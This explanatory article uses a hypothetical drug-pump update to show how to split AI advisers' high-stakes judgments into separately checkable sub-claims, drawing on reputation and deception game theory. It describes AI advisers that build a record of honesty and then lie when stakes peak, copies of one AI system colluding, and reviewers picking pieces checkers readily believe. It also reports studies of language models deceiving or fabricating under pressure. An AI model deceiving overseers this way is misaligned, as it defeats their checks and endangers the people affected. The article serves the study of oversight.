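# Splitting high-stakes AI judgments into small claims that can be checked separately

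## Why a good record does not justify trust in a decisive claim

Splitting a judgment into small claims is a way to use an AI system's advice without trusting it on anything large. Someone breaks a major conclusion into the smaller claims it rests on, then either checks those claims or makes sure that no single claim has much effect on the conclusion. The idea has roots in economics and bargaining theory, where researchers have long studied when an adviser with hidden motives will tell the truth. It is also part of research on AI oversight, which studies how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully inspect.

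An AI adviser often has information that the user lacks. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, lists everyday cases in which a model summarizes a resume, explains a legal clause or recommends an action based on a private database. Users without that information tend to rely on the system's track record.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a hospital group owns 2,000 drug pumps, the bedside machines that feed medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. When the manufacturer releases a software update for the pumps, the group asks an AI system to review it, and the system concludes that the update is safe to install. The same system has reviewed 300 earlier changes to the group's software, mostly to appointment screens and stock lists, and all 300 reports proved correct. A false report on any of those changes would have cost the group at most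 $50,000, but one on the pump update could injure patients in every ward, and the group's managers estimate the loss at $40 million.

The 300 correct reports are evidence that the system is not careless. If mistakes were random and the pump update were the same sort of job as the others, a run that long would put the error rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The reports are much weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest system can choose which report to falsify.

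### Friend and enemy

The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) gave this problem its standard form. It models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The other party may be a friend, who wants what the decision maker wants, or an enemy, who does not.

Morris (1997), who extended the model, describes how such a game works. In each round, the world is in one of two states, and a random draw sets how much the decision matters. The adviser has good information about the state, and the decision maker has none. The adviser makes a report, which does not directly reduce its own payoff, and the decision maker acts on it. Then the true state becomes public. The adviser knows its own motives, but the decision maker has only the adviser's record and a guess at how likely the adviser is to be a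 friend.

An enemy advising a decision maker has good reason to tell the truth at first. A lie about a small matter gains it little, and once the lie is discovered, the decision maker will discount everything it says afterward. By telling the truth, the enemy gives up that small gain but stays credible for a bigger occasion. It lies when the decision at hand is worth more to it than all the influence it would lose, and until then a patient enemy's record can be the same as a friend's.

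A good record may be only weak evidence that a reviewer can be trusted. Suppose the hospital group starts by putting the chance that its reviewer is an enemy at 1 in 20. If friends and enemies alike tell the truth about appointment screens, 300 true reports leave that chance at exactly 1 in 20. But if an enemy would lie in an average of one small report per hundred, and the group catches every lie, the enemy would get through 300 reports undetected only about 5 percent of the time. The same clean record would then cut the chance to about 1 in 390. So a clean record is evidence against an enemy that lies in small reports, but not against one that waits for a decisive claim.

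Testing the adviser on gradually larger matters is only a limited safeguard. Hua and Watson (2022) explain in *Starting small in project choice* that a manager who gives a new employee small jobs first may induce a bad employee to shirk while little is at risk. But if the manager raises the stakes quickly, a bad employee does better by behaving well until the stakes are high.

Political scientists have studied the same waiting problem from the deceiver's side. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use a double agent to mislead an opponent, since using the agent risks exposing him. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the answer to secret flaws in an enemy's computers. In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and using the flaw halves its chance of lasting another year.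 If an unused flaw has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year, the attacker should use it at once, whatever the stakes. If an unused flaw is certain to last, the attacker should wait until the stakes reach 4. Waiting makes the most sense when using the secret is likely to expose it, an unused secret is likely to last, and very large stakes are rare. A dishonest AI adviser that ordinary testing does not expose could meet all three conditions, with the pump update as the rare large stake.

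Later work on reputation has the same pattern. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize it as trust-building that is typically followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a sender that reports truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then starts rebuilding it. Relying on such a sender is riskiest when trust is highest, because that is when it starts to deceive.

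The evidence is mixed on whether today's AI systems behave like Sobel's enemy. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty meant a loss, such as crediting a teammate's work and losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. Models that had to answer at once favored honesty about 80 percent of the time, but the probability tended to fall as the loss grew. Reasoning first made them more honest. The models were choosing between options in a described situation and had no record of their own to protect, so the result suggests sensitivity to stakes but gives little evidence about whether they would stay honest to build trust and deceive later. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B deceived more at higher stakes on some datasets, but in another test appeared more willing to report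 a rule violation as the violation grew. The paper calls the relation "still very unclear."

### The trust bound and other terms

The deceiver's calculation determines the trust bound, which is the largest stake at which it would still rather tell the truth because it would lose more in future gains if discovered than it would win by lying. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the same point about agreements between people. Many of them hold because of the prospect of further agreements, "whose value outweighs the momentary gain from cheating."

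The bound's main weakness is that it depends on what the deceiver stands to lose in the future. In Hua and Watson's game, the level of trust scales both the rewards of cooperation and the gain from betrayal. Halving it in every period, present and future, therefore adds no deterrence, because the deceiver's potential loss shrinks along with the temptation. Deterrence requires the current stake to be small relative to the future rewards of cooperation. The bound is zero for a deceiver with no future rewards to protect, and effectively zero for one that could get everything it wants from a single successful lie.

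The trust bound also falls when lies are hard to discover. In Morris's game, players learn the truth after every round, which rarely happens in real settings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an online market and assumes that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less, so the same false claim draws fewer complaints as a seller's reputation grows. If users treat AI advisers the same way, a good record lowers the trust bound while tempting people to raise the stakes.

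The remaining terms are easiest to grasp on the pumps.

| Term | Meaning | On the drug pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The high-stakes judgment that someone wants to rely on | "The update is safe to install" |
| Sub-claim | One of the smaller claims into which someone splits the conclusion | "The new software still enforces the maximum dose for each drug" |
| Combining step | The claim that the sub-claims, if all true, establish the conclusion | "If the dose limits, alarms and battery controls all work, the update is safe" |
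| Stake | What someone loses by relying on a claim that is false | $40 million for the conclusion |
| Joint stake | What someone loses if several claims are false together, which can exceed the sum of their separate stakes | If a dose limit fails, the alarm brings a nurse. If the alarm fails too, nobody comes |
| Exposure | The total stake that someone relies on before the next point at which a lie would come to light | All 2,000 pumps if every hospital installs the update on one night; 20 pumps if a single ward tries it first |
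| Catch rate | The probability that a check rejects a claim that is false | 90 percent, for a test that finds nine out of ten broken dose limits |
| Spot check | Checking some of the sub-claims and accepting the rest unchecked | Engineers test 10 sub-claims out of 60 |
| Process supervision | Training a model on judgments of each step it takes; outcome supervision judges only the final result | Trainers grade every step of a review, instead of only the verdict |
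| Obfuscated argument | An argument with a false step that nobody, perhaps not even its author, can feasibly locate | A case for safety in 5,000 steps that ends in a wrong verdict, though each step looks sound |

Exposure is closely related to the idea of low stakes in AI research. In the 2021 essay *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when the damage AI systems can do before retraining corrects them is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano also warns that small decisions do not guarantee safety, because a situation can still get worse piece by piece if people do not understand the pieces.

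### Keeping each reliance small

Axelrod argues that people have to trust something even when the stakes are high, and cites the sociologist Erving Goffman for the opposing view that they should trust nothing. Splitting is meant to keep each act of trust small by dividing the conclusion until no single act exceeds the trust bound. The hospital group would ask for the claims beneath the $40 million verdict, such as one about dose limits and another about alarms, and rely on each only as far as the reviewer's record and incentives justify, instead of deciding whether to believe the verdict as a whole.

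Schelling illustrated the underlying tactic with two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they pay in small installments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither ever risks more than one installment. Axelrod similarly suggested that treaty negotiators can sometimes stage a withdrawal or an arms reduction to spread the stakes fairly evenly across the stages, so that neither side ever stands to gain more than it would lose from a surprise betrayal.

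Equal stakes are not enough by themselves. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker who faces the same stakes every year strikes immediately and continues for as long as possible. Equal stakes remove the reason to wait, but the attacker still has a reason to cheat unless cheating would forfeit valuable future benefits. Spreading a stake over many rounds also doesn't always keep it small to the end. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies the reverse case, in which the party receiving the advice has the hidden motive. Both sides prefer to spread the total stake over as many rounds as possible, but when the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes stay tiny for a long time and then grow quickly near the end.

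Experimental support for Schelling's reasoning is also weaker than the example suggests. In *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005), people in groups of three gave chips to a common account, either in one round or over several. They gave more over several rounds. But initial giving was just as high when people weren't told what their group had given. If the point of small steps was to test the others' good faith, it should have been lower.

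In the Red Cross case, installments arrive one after another, so a donor who sees a cheat can stop. But sub-claims about a software update for the pumps may all arrive together, and the hospitals may act on them all at once. If the group accepts 60 sub-claims on Monday and updates every pump on Tuesday, its exposure is still $40 million. To reduce it, the group must find false claims before Tuesday or install the update in stages.

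Small stakes can make an honest adviser less truthful. Morris showed that a good adviser who cares about future influence may distort its advice to avoid resembling a bad one. If dishonest reviewers are known to favor calling code safe, an honest reviewer can gain credibility by calling harmless code unsafe, and on a trivial claim that credibility may matter more to the reviewer than accuracy. In Morris's model, with the value of reputation held fixed, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser always tells the truth if the decision matters enough, but the advice carries no information if the decision matters too little.

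### Deterrence, verification and honest error

Splitting could protect the hospital group by deterring the adviser from lying, but deterrence works only if the adviser has something to lose and responds to the prospect of losing it. Yang and colleagues tested a version of deterrence on language models that wrote product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent, even though they were told to be honest. The platform could not check whether the listings were true, so the researchers had it lower a seller's rating, and with it the seller's sales, when complaints rose above the normal level. The models fabricated far less when lying reduced their sales.

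That is decent evidence that deterrence can work on AI systems, but the restraint depended on giving the model a short note whenever its rating fell, prompting it to reconsider what it had done. Stating the reputation rule in the instructions alone did not produce the same self-correction. For deterrence to work, an adviser has to connect the penalty with its own conduct, which the rational enemy in the economic models does automatically.

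Splitting could also allow verification, by making each part so easy to check that nobody needs to trust the adviser. An engineer who tests the maximum dose of morphine on a real pump learns whether the limit works, whatever the reviewer's motives. A spot check may deter a liar from lying anywhere, if the liar cannot predict which claims the engineers will pick and has enough to lose, but it verifies only the claims they test. Unlike deterrence, verification does not depend on future dealings with the adviser or a penalty for lying, but it needs sub-claims that someone can settle and a way of combining them that someone can check.

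A third concern is honest error. The reviewer might misread micrograms as milligrams and report in good faith that the dose limits are correct. Penalties cannot deter a mistake that the reviewer does not know it is making. A check can catch it, provided the checker does not misread the units in the same way. Honest errors are not timed for a valuable moment, as lies can be, so the record is a better guide to them than to lies, but only for similar work. Reviewing 300 changes to appointment screens and stock lists gave the reviewer little occasion to confuse units of dose.

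## Working out how much each claim may carry

How much a claim may carry depends on what a deceiver would gain and lose by lying about it, and on when the lie would be discovered. One set of invented numbers is enough to derive the rules. The total stake is 100 points, which for the drug pumps is $40 million, so each point is worth $400,000. The reviewer is a deceiver that gains whatever the hospital group loses, and it would lose future gains worth 12 points if caught. In the formulas, S is the stake of a claim and V is the value of those future gains.

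### When the truth comes out after reliance

In the simplest case, the group cannot check a claim beforehand but always finds out afterward whether it was true. A lie then brings the deceiver S and costs it V, so the deceiver prefers the truth as long as

S ≤ V.

With V at 12, the trust bound is 12 points. If a single claim carries all 100 points, the deceiver has a reason to lie, because lying leaves them 88 points ahead. But if the group relies on twenty claims of 5 points each, and learns the truth about each one before relying on the next, the deceiver would gain 5 points from a lie and lose 12, so they do better to be honest every time.

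These numbers illustrate Schelling's Red Cross tactic. Schelling argued that two parties who will never deal with each other again can still create something like a continuing relationship by dividing the issue into consecutive parts. The parts have to be consecutive because the bound applies to the group's total exposure at any one time. Relying on two 5-point claims at once creates an exposure of 10, which is within the bound. Relying on three creates an exposure of 15, and a deceiver that lied about all three would be 3 points ahead even after losing the value of future dealings. If the group relies on all twenty at once, the exposure is 100 again, and a deceiver could gain as much by lying as it could before the issue was divided.

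A deceiver in that position has no reason to stop at one lie, since it would lose everything it has at stake if even one were discovered. The same logic appears in the economics of price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which competing with each other in several markets helps firms collude. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact* describes the mechanism: each firm's incentive constraints add up across markets. A firm that expects to be punished in every market for cheating in one may as well cheat in all of them, so it compares its total gain from cheating with its total loss from punishment.

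Pooling of this kind can help the hospital group. Suppose the reviewer also works for the group's pharmacy. By lying, it could gain 15 points on the pumps and has 12 to lose, while in the pharmacy it could gain 2 and has 8 to lose. If each department reacts only to lies told to itself, the reviewer lies about the pumps. If both departments would drop the reviewer after a lie to either, it could gain at most 17 and would lose 20, so it stays honest. Pooling adds nothing when the departments are alike. With two departments that each offer 15 to gain and 12 to lose, the reviewer could gain 30 and lose 24, so it would still lie.

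Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, worked out this arithmetic for a firm that makes informal promises to its staff. If all the workers withdraw their goodwill when the firm breaks a promise to any one of them, its promises need to satisfy only one summed condition rather than one for each worker. But the workers must be able to see how the firm treats their colleagues, and a misunderstanding can end the firm's relationship with all of them. A hospital group that dropped its reviewer everywhere after one false report would run a similar risk, because the report might be an honest mistake.

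A lie is also rarely certain to be discovered. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) models a person who faces a temptation of a different size in each round, and whose public record shows only the number of past betrayals. The person gives in when the temptation exceeds the future value they would lose from one more recorded betrayal, multiplied by the chance of surviving to the next round and by 1 − r − q, where r is the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded and q is the chance that an honest act is recorded as a betrayal. If the hospital group misses 30 percent of lies and mistakes 10 percent of true reports for lies, the last factor is 0.6. A future worth 12 points then deters only lies worth up to 7.2 points, so the group can rely on one 5-point claim at a time instead of two.

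In the same model, a person can stay honest forever if the largest possible temptation is below a fixed bound. With perfect records, a 95 percent chance of surviving each round and no second chances, the bound is 19 times the gain from an honest round. If 10 percent of betrayals go unrecorded and 5 percent of honest acts are recorded as betrayals, the bound drops to about 8 times that gain. A temptation above the bound can matter even if it is rare. Aperjis and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller who is generally trustworthy but lies about an occasional very expensive item. The seller's summary score doesn't show this because it leaves out prices.

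Forgiveness also weakens deterrence. In one of their examples, temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the chance of surviving each round is again 95 percent. The equations imply that someone who would lose all trust after one betrayal gives in only to temptations above about 19.3, or roughly 4 percent of the time. If others overlook the first betrayal, someone with a clean record gives in to temptations above about 14.4, or 28 percent of the time. A person with a clean record is therefore more dangerous here, because they can betray once without losing trust. In Sobel's model, by contrast, a good reputation makes an enemy less likely to lie. The results differ because everyone in this model has the same morals. In this example, the best policy for those deciding whether to trust is to allow no second chance.

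### When a check comes first

The calculation changes if someone checks the claim before the group relies on it. To take the harder case, assume that a lie that survives the check never comes to light. With a catch rate of c, the deceiver gets away with the lie with probability 1 − c and gains S. With probability c the group rejects the claim, and the deceiver loses V. Honesty is at least as good as lying when (1 − c)S ≤ cV, which rearranges to

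c ≥ S / (S + V).

The catch rate has to be at least 100/112, or 89 percent, for a claim that carries 100 points, but only 5/17, or 29 percent, for a claim that carries 5. A fairly crude test can therefore deter a lie about a small claim.

If a lie that passes the check would still be discovered after someone relied on it, the required catch rate falls to 1 − V/S. A 5-point claim still needs no check. A 100-point claim needs a catch rate of 88 percent even then, because later punishment does little to deter a deceiver who stands to gain eight times what it could lose.

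The 29 percent figure assumes that the group stops relying on all of the reviewer's claims once it catches one lie. Suppose the reviewer lies about two 5-point claims and the two checks are independent. Both lies go undetected about half the time, so the reviewer has an about even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 12, and on average it loses more than it gains. But if the group throws out only the claim that failed and still relies on the other, the reviewer gains about 7 points on average and loses about 6. With twenty lies under this second rule, it gains about 71 points on average and can lose no more than 12.

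A small lie also has to carry as heavy a penalty as a large one. If the group punished in proportion, with a loss of 12 points for a 100-point lie and 0.6 points for a 5-point lie, the smaller claim would need a catch rate of 5/5.6, or 89 percent. The 100-point claim needs the same rate, so dividing the stake would not reduce the catch rate required.

Heavy penalties for small offenses are hard to make credible, though. Schelling pointed out that a country receiving foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all of it, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut the aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. A hospital group that depends on its reviewer has the same problem, since the reviewer may doubt that the group would drop it over one wrong statement about a battery indicator. Schelling also noted that the person under threat can use the same tactic,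 by taking steps that are each too small to trigger the punishment. A deceptive reviewer could slightly distort each of the twenty claims without ever giving the group a clear reason to drop it.

### Rising and falling stakes

So far, V has been a fixed 12 points of business outside the pump review. If the reviewer had nothing to lose except its role in the remaining claims, the arrangement could fail, starting with the last claim. The reviewer would lie on the twentieth claim because it would have no later role to lose. The group would foresee this and refuse to rely on that claim. The reviewer would then have nothing to lose by lying on the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier claim, back to the first.

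Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, offer a solution to this problem for two or more parties who take turns making contributions that they cannot take back. Each party stops contributing if another fails to do its share. The solution assumes that at least one party will not bother to cheat for a very small gain. The last contribution therefore has to be small, but earlier ones can be larger because more future cooperation depends on them. In one example, neither a buyer nor a seller will cheat for a gain of 1 percent of the total surplus. Equal installments then take 50 rounds, because they must all be as small as the last one. If each installment is as large as its stage allows, 18 rounds are enough.

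The same calculation applies to the pumps. Suppose the reviewer has 12 points of outside business to lose and earns a fee whenever the group relies on a true claim, equal to 10 percent of that claim's stake. The last claim can carry 12 points. The one before it can carry 13.2, because a lie there would also forfeit the last fee, and the one before that can carry 14.5. Seven claims sized this way can cover the full 100 points, while it would take nine claims of equal size, since each could carry at most 12.

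Martin and Schlag found that contributions typically shrink toward the end, though they give one exception. When three people contribute to a common fund, contributions don't shrink this way if each unit contributed returns less than about 0.347 to each member. The exception is narrow because the game only makes sense if that return is above one third.

The chip experiment by Duffy and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people reason backward in this way. In some sessions, each member of the group received a 10-cent bonus if the common account reached its full 12 chips. If the account fills, a player who has given one chip in each of four rounds ends up with 90 cents with the bonus and 80 cents without it. Holding back the last chip leaves that player with 85 cents either way. Without the bonus, a selfish player would therefore hold back the last chip, and cooperation should collapse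 from the last round backward. But people gave more over four rounds than in one round whether or not there was a bonus. An AI system that calculates its interests more strictly than the students did might behave more as the theory predicts.

Other models support the opposite order, with rising stakes, but they address a different problem, in which the user does not know whether the adviser is honest and wants dishonest advisers to reveal themselves while little is at stake. In Hua and Watson's model of a manager and a new employee, how fast trust can grow before a bad employee prefers to delay betrayal depends on how much the employee could gain from it. At the discount rate used in the paper's illustrations, an employee who could gain more than about 10.5 times the benefit of a round of cooperation will eventually betray the manager. If the gain is 30 times that benefit, the employee does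 better to wait another round whenever trust is about to grow by more than 6.8 percent. If it is 11.5 times, growth of 0.9 percent is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The same payoffs and the same mix of employees can therefore lead to very different outcomes. In one of Hua and Watson's equilibria, every bad employee betrays in the first round, while in another they all wait until round 30, when trust reaches its maximum. A manager who wants the first outcome has to raise the stakes slowly, and how slowly depends on a number that only the employee knows.

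Atakan and colleagues also show how to divide the total stake between rounds when the person receiving the advice may be biased. Let b be the distance between the decision a biased receiver wants and the one the adviser wants, on a scale where the two possible states of the world are 1 apart. When the bias is large and the receiver's reputation is poor, the best division over two rounds leaves 4b²/(1 + 4b²) of the stake for the second round. That is 80 percent if b is 1, and 94 percent if b is 2. With less at stake in the second round, a biased receiver would exploit the adviser in the first round.

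Deterrence does not protect the large final stake, since a biased receiver always exploits it. Rising stakes work because some biased receivers give themselves away in the first round, so one who reaches the second without doing so is more likely to be unbiased. This helps people learn whom they are dealing with. If they already know the receiver is an opportunist, falling stakes keep it honest to the end. Falling stakes seem safer for the pump update, because a rising schedule would put the most weight on the last claim, when a deceiver that had waited would have the least left to lose.

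### An experiment on gradual trust

Starting small has a downside when most people would have been trustworthy anyway. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) measured the downsides and benefits in 48 laboratory sessions with 684 students. Each treatment had eight senders and eight receivers. A sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who then either returned the trust or defaulted. Senders could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only high trust or none in the all-or-nothing version.

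With the baseline payoffs, a sender got 24 points for not trusting. For low trust, the sender got 32 points if the receiver returned it and 20 if not. For high trust, the sender got 56 or 0. After each round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. One of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust, and the students knew this.

The researchers compared the two versions under four sets of conditions. They measured joint payoffs on an index from 0, the result with no trust, to 1, the result with full cooperation.

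| Conditions | Gradual | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Senders lose more if a receiver defaults on medium or high trust | 0.266 | 0.314 |
| Senders gain less from cooperation | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Senders gain less, and three of the eight receivers always default | 0.130 | 0.012 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the baseline, many senders were willing to risk high trust, so the option to start small mostly delayed cooperation that would have happened anyway. When three receivers were certain to default, most senders in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust anyone, and small steps made some cooperation possible.

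A hospital group worried about deception would care more about the senders' payoffs than about the joint total. Senders did significantly better with gradual trust only in the last set of conditions, where their index was −0.011, compared with −0.135 in the all-or-nothing game. Small steps prevented most of their losses there, but left them no better off than if they had never trusted. In the baseline, receivers bore most of the losses from gradual trust.

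The receivers also behaved somewhat like the waiting deceivers in the models. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, they reciprocated low trust 59 percent of the time and high trust 24 percent of the time. The players were students playing for about €33 each, with no way to check a receiver's intentions beforehand. The results support the general argument for small steps when dishonesty is common, but a hospital group cannot use them to work out how large its own steps should be.

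### Three ways that stakes combine

Twenty claims worth 5 points each total 100 only if the stakes are additive, meaning that each false claim causes its own share of the loss. For example, if one estimate is false in a budget made up of twenty separate cost estimates, the group loses 5 points on that item, and the other nineteen are still sound.

The argument for the pump update, by contrast, is that the update is safe because the dose limits work, the alarms work, the battery controls work, and so on. If the claim about the dose limits is false, the update is unsafe however good the alarms are, and a group that has installed it on all 2,000 pumps may lose the whole $40 million. These are weakest-link stakes, where any one false claim causes the entire loss. If the argument is written out as twenty claims, each one still has the full $40 million at stake rather than $2 million, so each still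 carries 100 points and needs a catch rate of 89 percent.

Splitting an argument usually produces weakest-link stakes, since the conclusion normally needs each premise. A claim's size doesn't indicate its stake. Martin and Schlag suggest that a bicycle seller could ship the bicycle without a cheap but essential part, such as the joint that holds the handlebar, and send the part after the buyer has paid in full. The seller has little reason to withhold such a cheap part, and the buyer cannot ride without it. A claim about one line of the pump software can also be small but essential.

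Two claims can also have a joint stake, such as the claims that a pump's dose limit works and that an alarm will bring a nurse if the limit fails. If either failure alone does no harm but both together lose 100 points, someone who assesses the claims one at a time will give each a stake of zero and may check neither. A deceiver can then lie about both and gain the full 100 points.

One formula covers all these cases. For any set of claims that the deceiver might falsify together, let L be the loss if exactly those claims are false, and let C be the probability that the checks reject at least one of them. If, as before, one rejection stops all reliance and a lie that passes the checks is never discovered, deterrence requires C ≥ L/(L + V) for every such set.

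| How the stakes combine | Loss from one false claim | Catch rate needed for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: twenty shares of 5 | 5 | 29 percent |
| Weakest-link: any false claim causes the whole loss | 100 | 89 percent |
| Joint: two claims must be false together | 0 alone, 100 as a pair | 67 percent, if the checks are independent |

Joint stakes require a lower catch rate than weakest-link stakes because the deceiver has to get two lies past two checks. If each check independently catches 67 percent of lies, both lies get through about 11 percent of the time. If the two checks share a blind spot and always fail together, the second adds nothing, and the required rate goes back up to 89 percent.

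Levin's model of employment has a similar condition. When a firm makes separate promises to workers whose contributions depend on each other, the condition for keeping those promises has to hold for every subset of workers, because the firm might cheat several of them at once. Twenty sub-claims have more than a million subsets, so a reviewer cannot find joint stakes by checking every subset by hand.

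The hospital group can make the stakes additive by splitting the decision instead of the argument. If it installs the update on 100 pumps at a time, each batch puts 5 points at stake, even though every batch relies on the same conclusion. The exposure stays at 5 points as long as a flaw would show up in one batch before the group installs the next. Installing two batches together would put 10 points at stake, which is still within the bound of 12. But the exposure will reach 100 if a flaw goes unnoticed in every batch or appears only when every pump runs the new software.

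Splitting the argument can still raise the catch rate. An engineer may have no test that would catch 89 percent of false claims that "the update is safe", but may be able to find nearly every broken dose limit by running the pump. The hospital group can test the individual claims before the first batch and also limit how many pumps are exposed if those tests miss something.

### What the deceiver gains and loses

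All of these rules depend on V, which the hospital group does not know. If V is 3 points instead of 12, a 5-point claim is already above the trust bound, and the catch rate needed to deter a lie about it rises from 29 to 63 percent. The reviewer's record doesn't help much, because none of the 300 earlier software changes put more than an eighth of a point at stake, a fortieth of the stake in a 5-point claim. If the reviewer is a deceiver, and the group would have discovered its lies, the group can conclude only that lies that small were not worth telling.

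In Hua and Watson's model, too, the employee's gain from betrayal is private information. If that gain is above the limit, the employee will eventually betray the manager, whatever schedule the manager chooses. V can also change suddenly. If the reviewer learns that the group plans to replace it next month, the 12 points may fall to almost nothing, and the reviewer may then lie about a claim that was safe to rely on before.

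The calculations also assume that the deceiver gains exactly what the group loses. A deceiver with other aims may gain much more, and the required catch rate depends on that gain. If a successful lie about the pumps were worth 1,000 points to the reviewer, the required catch rate would be about 99 percent. If the lie were worth more than any future the group could offer, the threat of later punishment would not be enough to deter the reviewer. The group would also need a check beforehand, and the more the lie was worth, the closer to perfect that check would have to be. Levin reaches a similar limit, finding that when the future counts for almost nothing, it may be impossible to sustain any informal agreement.

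Splitting the decision doesn't necessarily split the deceiver's gain. A deceiver that wanted to harm one particular patient could get everything it wanted from the first 100 pumps. The group would limit its loss to 5 points, but the deceiver would have as much to gain from lying as before.

The group might try to limit each reviewer's temptation to lie by giving the twenty claims to twenty reviewers, so that each has only 5 points to gain and 12 to lose. This works if the reviewers act independently, but copies of the same AI system may share aims and lie in the same direction without communicating. If the group treats the copies as separate advisers and drops only the one it catches, they might lose very little, because the other nineteen can continue.

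The group can increase the penalty for lying by treating all the copies as one adviser, so that one caught lie ends its reliance on every copy. But then it also has to add up what the copies could gain by lying. If the system's whole future with the group is worth 12 points, twenty copies that each vouch for a 5-point claim on the same night could together gain 100 points by lying and lose 12 if caught.

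## Splitting the conclusion into claims

Before the hospital group can set a stake or a catch rate for each claim, it has to work out which claims the verdict on the pump update depends on. A tree is a convenient way to lay them out, with the conclusion at the top and the sub-claims that support it underneath. The group then splits any sub-claim that is still too large to check into smaller ones.

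### Building the tree

The conclusion has to be precise enough that someone could show it to be false. "The update is safe to install" doesn't specify which pumps it covers or what would count as unsafe. A more precise version is "Installing version 5 on all 2,000 pumps will not injure any patient whom the current version would have left unharmed."

The group then lists what would have to be true for that conclusion to hold. One level down, the tree might look like this:

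| Part | Claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | Version 5 refuses any rate above the maximum dose for each drug | Enter rates just above each limit on a real pump |
| Alarms | Every fault that sets off an alarm now will still do so | Cause each fault on a test bench |
| Battery controls | A pump that loses mains power runs for as long as before | Unplug several pumps and time them |
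| Stored settings | Installation keeps the settings that nurses have entered | Compare the settings before and after |
| Interrupted installation | A pump that loses power halfway through returns to a working version | Cut the power at different moments |
| Combining step | If all five claims are true, the installation will not injure any patient whom the current version would have left unharmed | Look for a way to harm a patient while all five hold |

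The combining step contains the claim that the list of sub-claims is complete, but it is easy to leave out because it looks like a formality. Suppose version 5 also changes how pumps receive drug orders over the hospital network, and occasionally sends one patient's order to the pump at the next bed. All five sub-claims could be true and the update would still be dangerous. The combining step would be false, and nobody would have thought to check it if it hadn't been written down. It gets the full 100 points, like any other claim the conclusion needs.

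Splitting a claim further adds another combining step. If each of the five sub-claims rests on 12 smaller ones, the tree has 60 claims at the bottom and six combining steps, one for each sub-claim and one for the conclusion.

Splitting can stop once someone can check a claim without first settling any of the others. The claim about dose limits may already qualify, since an engineer can test it by running a pump. "The alarms give nurses enough time to react" doesn't qualify, because the time nurses have depends on how fast a pump can deliver a drug, which depends on whether the dose limits work. The group can fix this by writing the assumption into the claim: "If the pump is running at its maximum permitted rate, a nurse has at least one minute to respond."

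### Amplification and factored cognition

In AI research, this approach draws heavily on a proposal by Paul Christiano called amplification. A person works with many copies of a simple AI assistant, gives each copy part of a problem and combines their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team with less computation, a step Christiano calls distillation. The person gets copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. The assistants are meant to become more capable in each cycle without acquiring harmful goals.

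Factored cognition is the broader idea of solving a problem by dividing it among people or models who each see only a small part of it. The research organization Ought later tested it with judges who worked in isolation.

Splitting has to do more in amplification than it does for the hospital group, because the small parts have to produce an answer that no single worker could have found. The group already has an answer from its reviewer and needs the parts only to check it.

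### How finely to split

Most of the experimental evidence comes from automated fact-checking, in which programs split a text into short claims and compare each one with documents. The number of claims found in a text varies widely between programs. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on chatbot answers in six test settings. The average number of sub-claims ranged from 1.66 to 22.92, depending on the method. The lowest average came from a method that worked on whole answers. The others first divided the answers into sentences, and their averages still ranged from 6.70 to 22.92.

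Splitting text into more claims did not make checking more accurate. The method that produced 22.92 claims scored 65.5 percent on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives supported and unsupported text equal weight. The researchers' own method produced 8.14 claims and scored 71.8 percent.

Splitting a conclusion very finely can lead to more sound conclusions being rejected, because these systems usually accept a text only if every sub-claim passes. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 true claim in 100 and its mistakes are independent, it will reject a sound conclusion with 5 sub-claims about 5 percent of the time, and one with 60 sub-claims about 45 percent of the time.

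The best claim size also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident language models were in their verdicts on claims containing different numbers of facts. When the models had access to documents, one was most confident about claims with a single fact, and another about claims with four. Confidence was closely correlated with accuracy across the tests.

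Lu and colleagues then trained a program to keep splitting until the checker became more confident. This raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on one set of texts, but sometimes lowered it on another. When the program split four-fact claims from ChatGPT, a checker with access to documents was right only 65 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 89 percent with four standard splitting methods, even though it was slightly more confident than with any of them. A dishonest reviewer could exploit the same weakness by choosing pieces that the hospital's engineers find easy to believe.

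### How much context each claim needs

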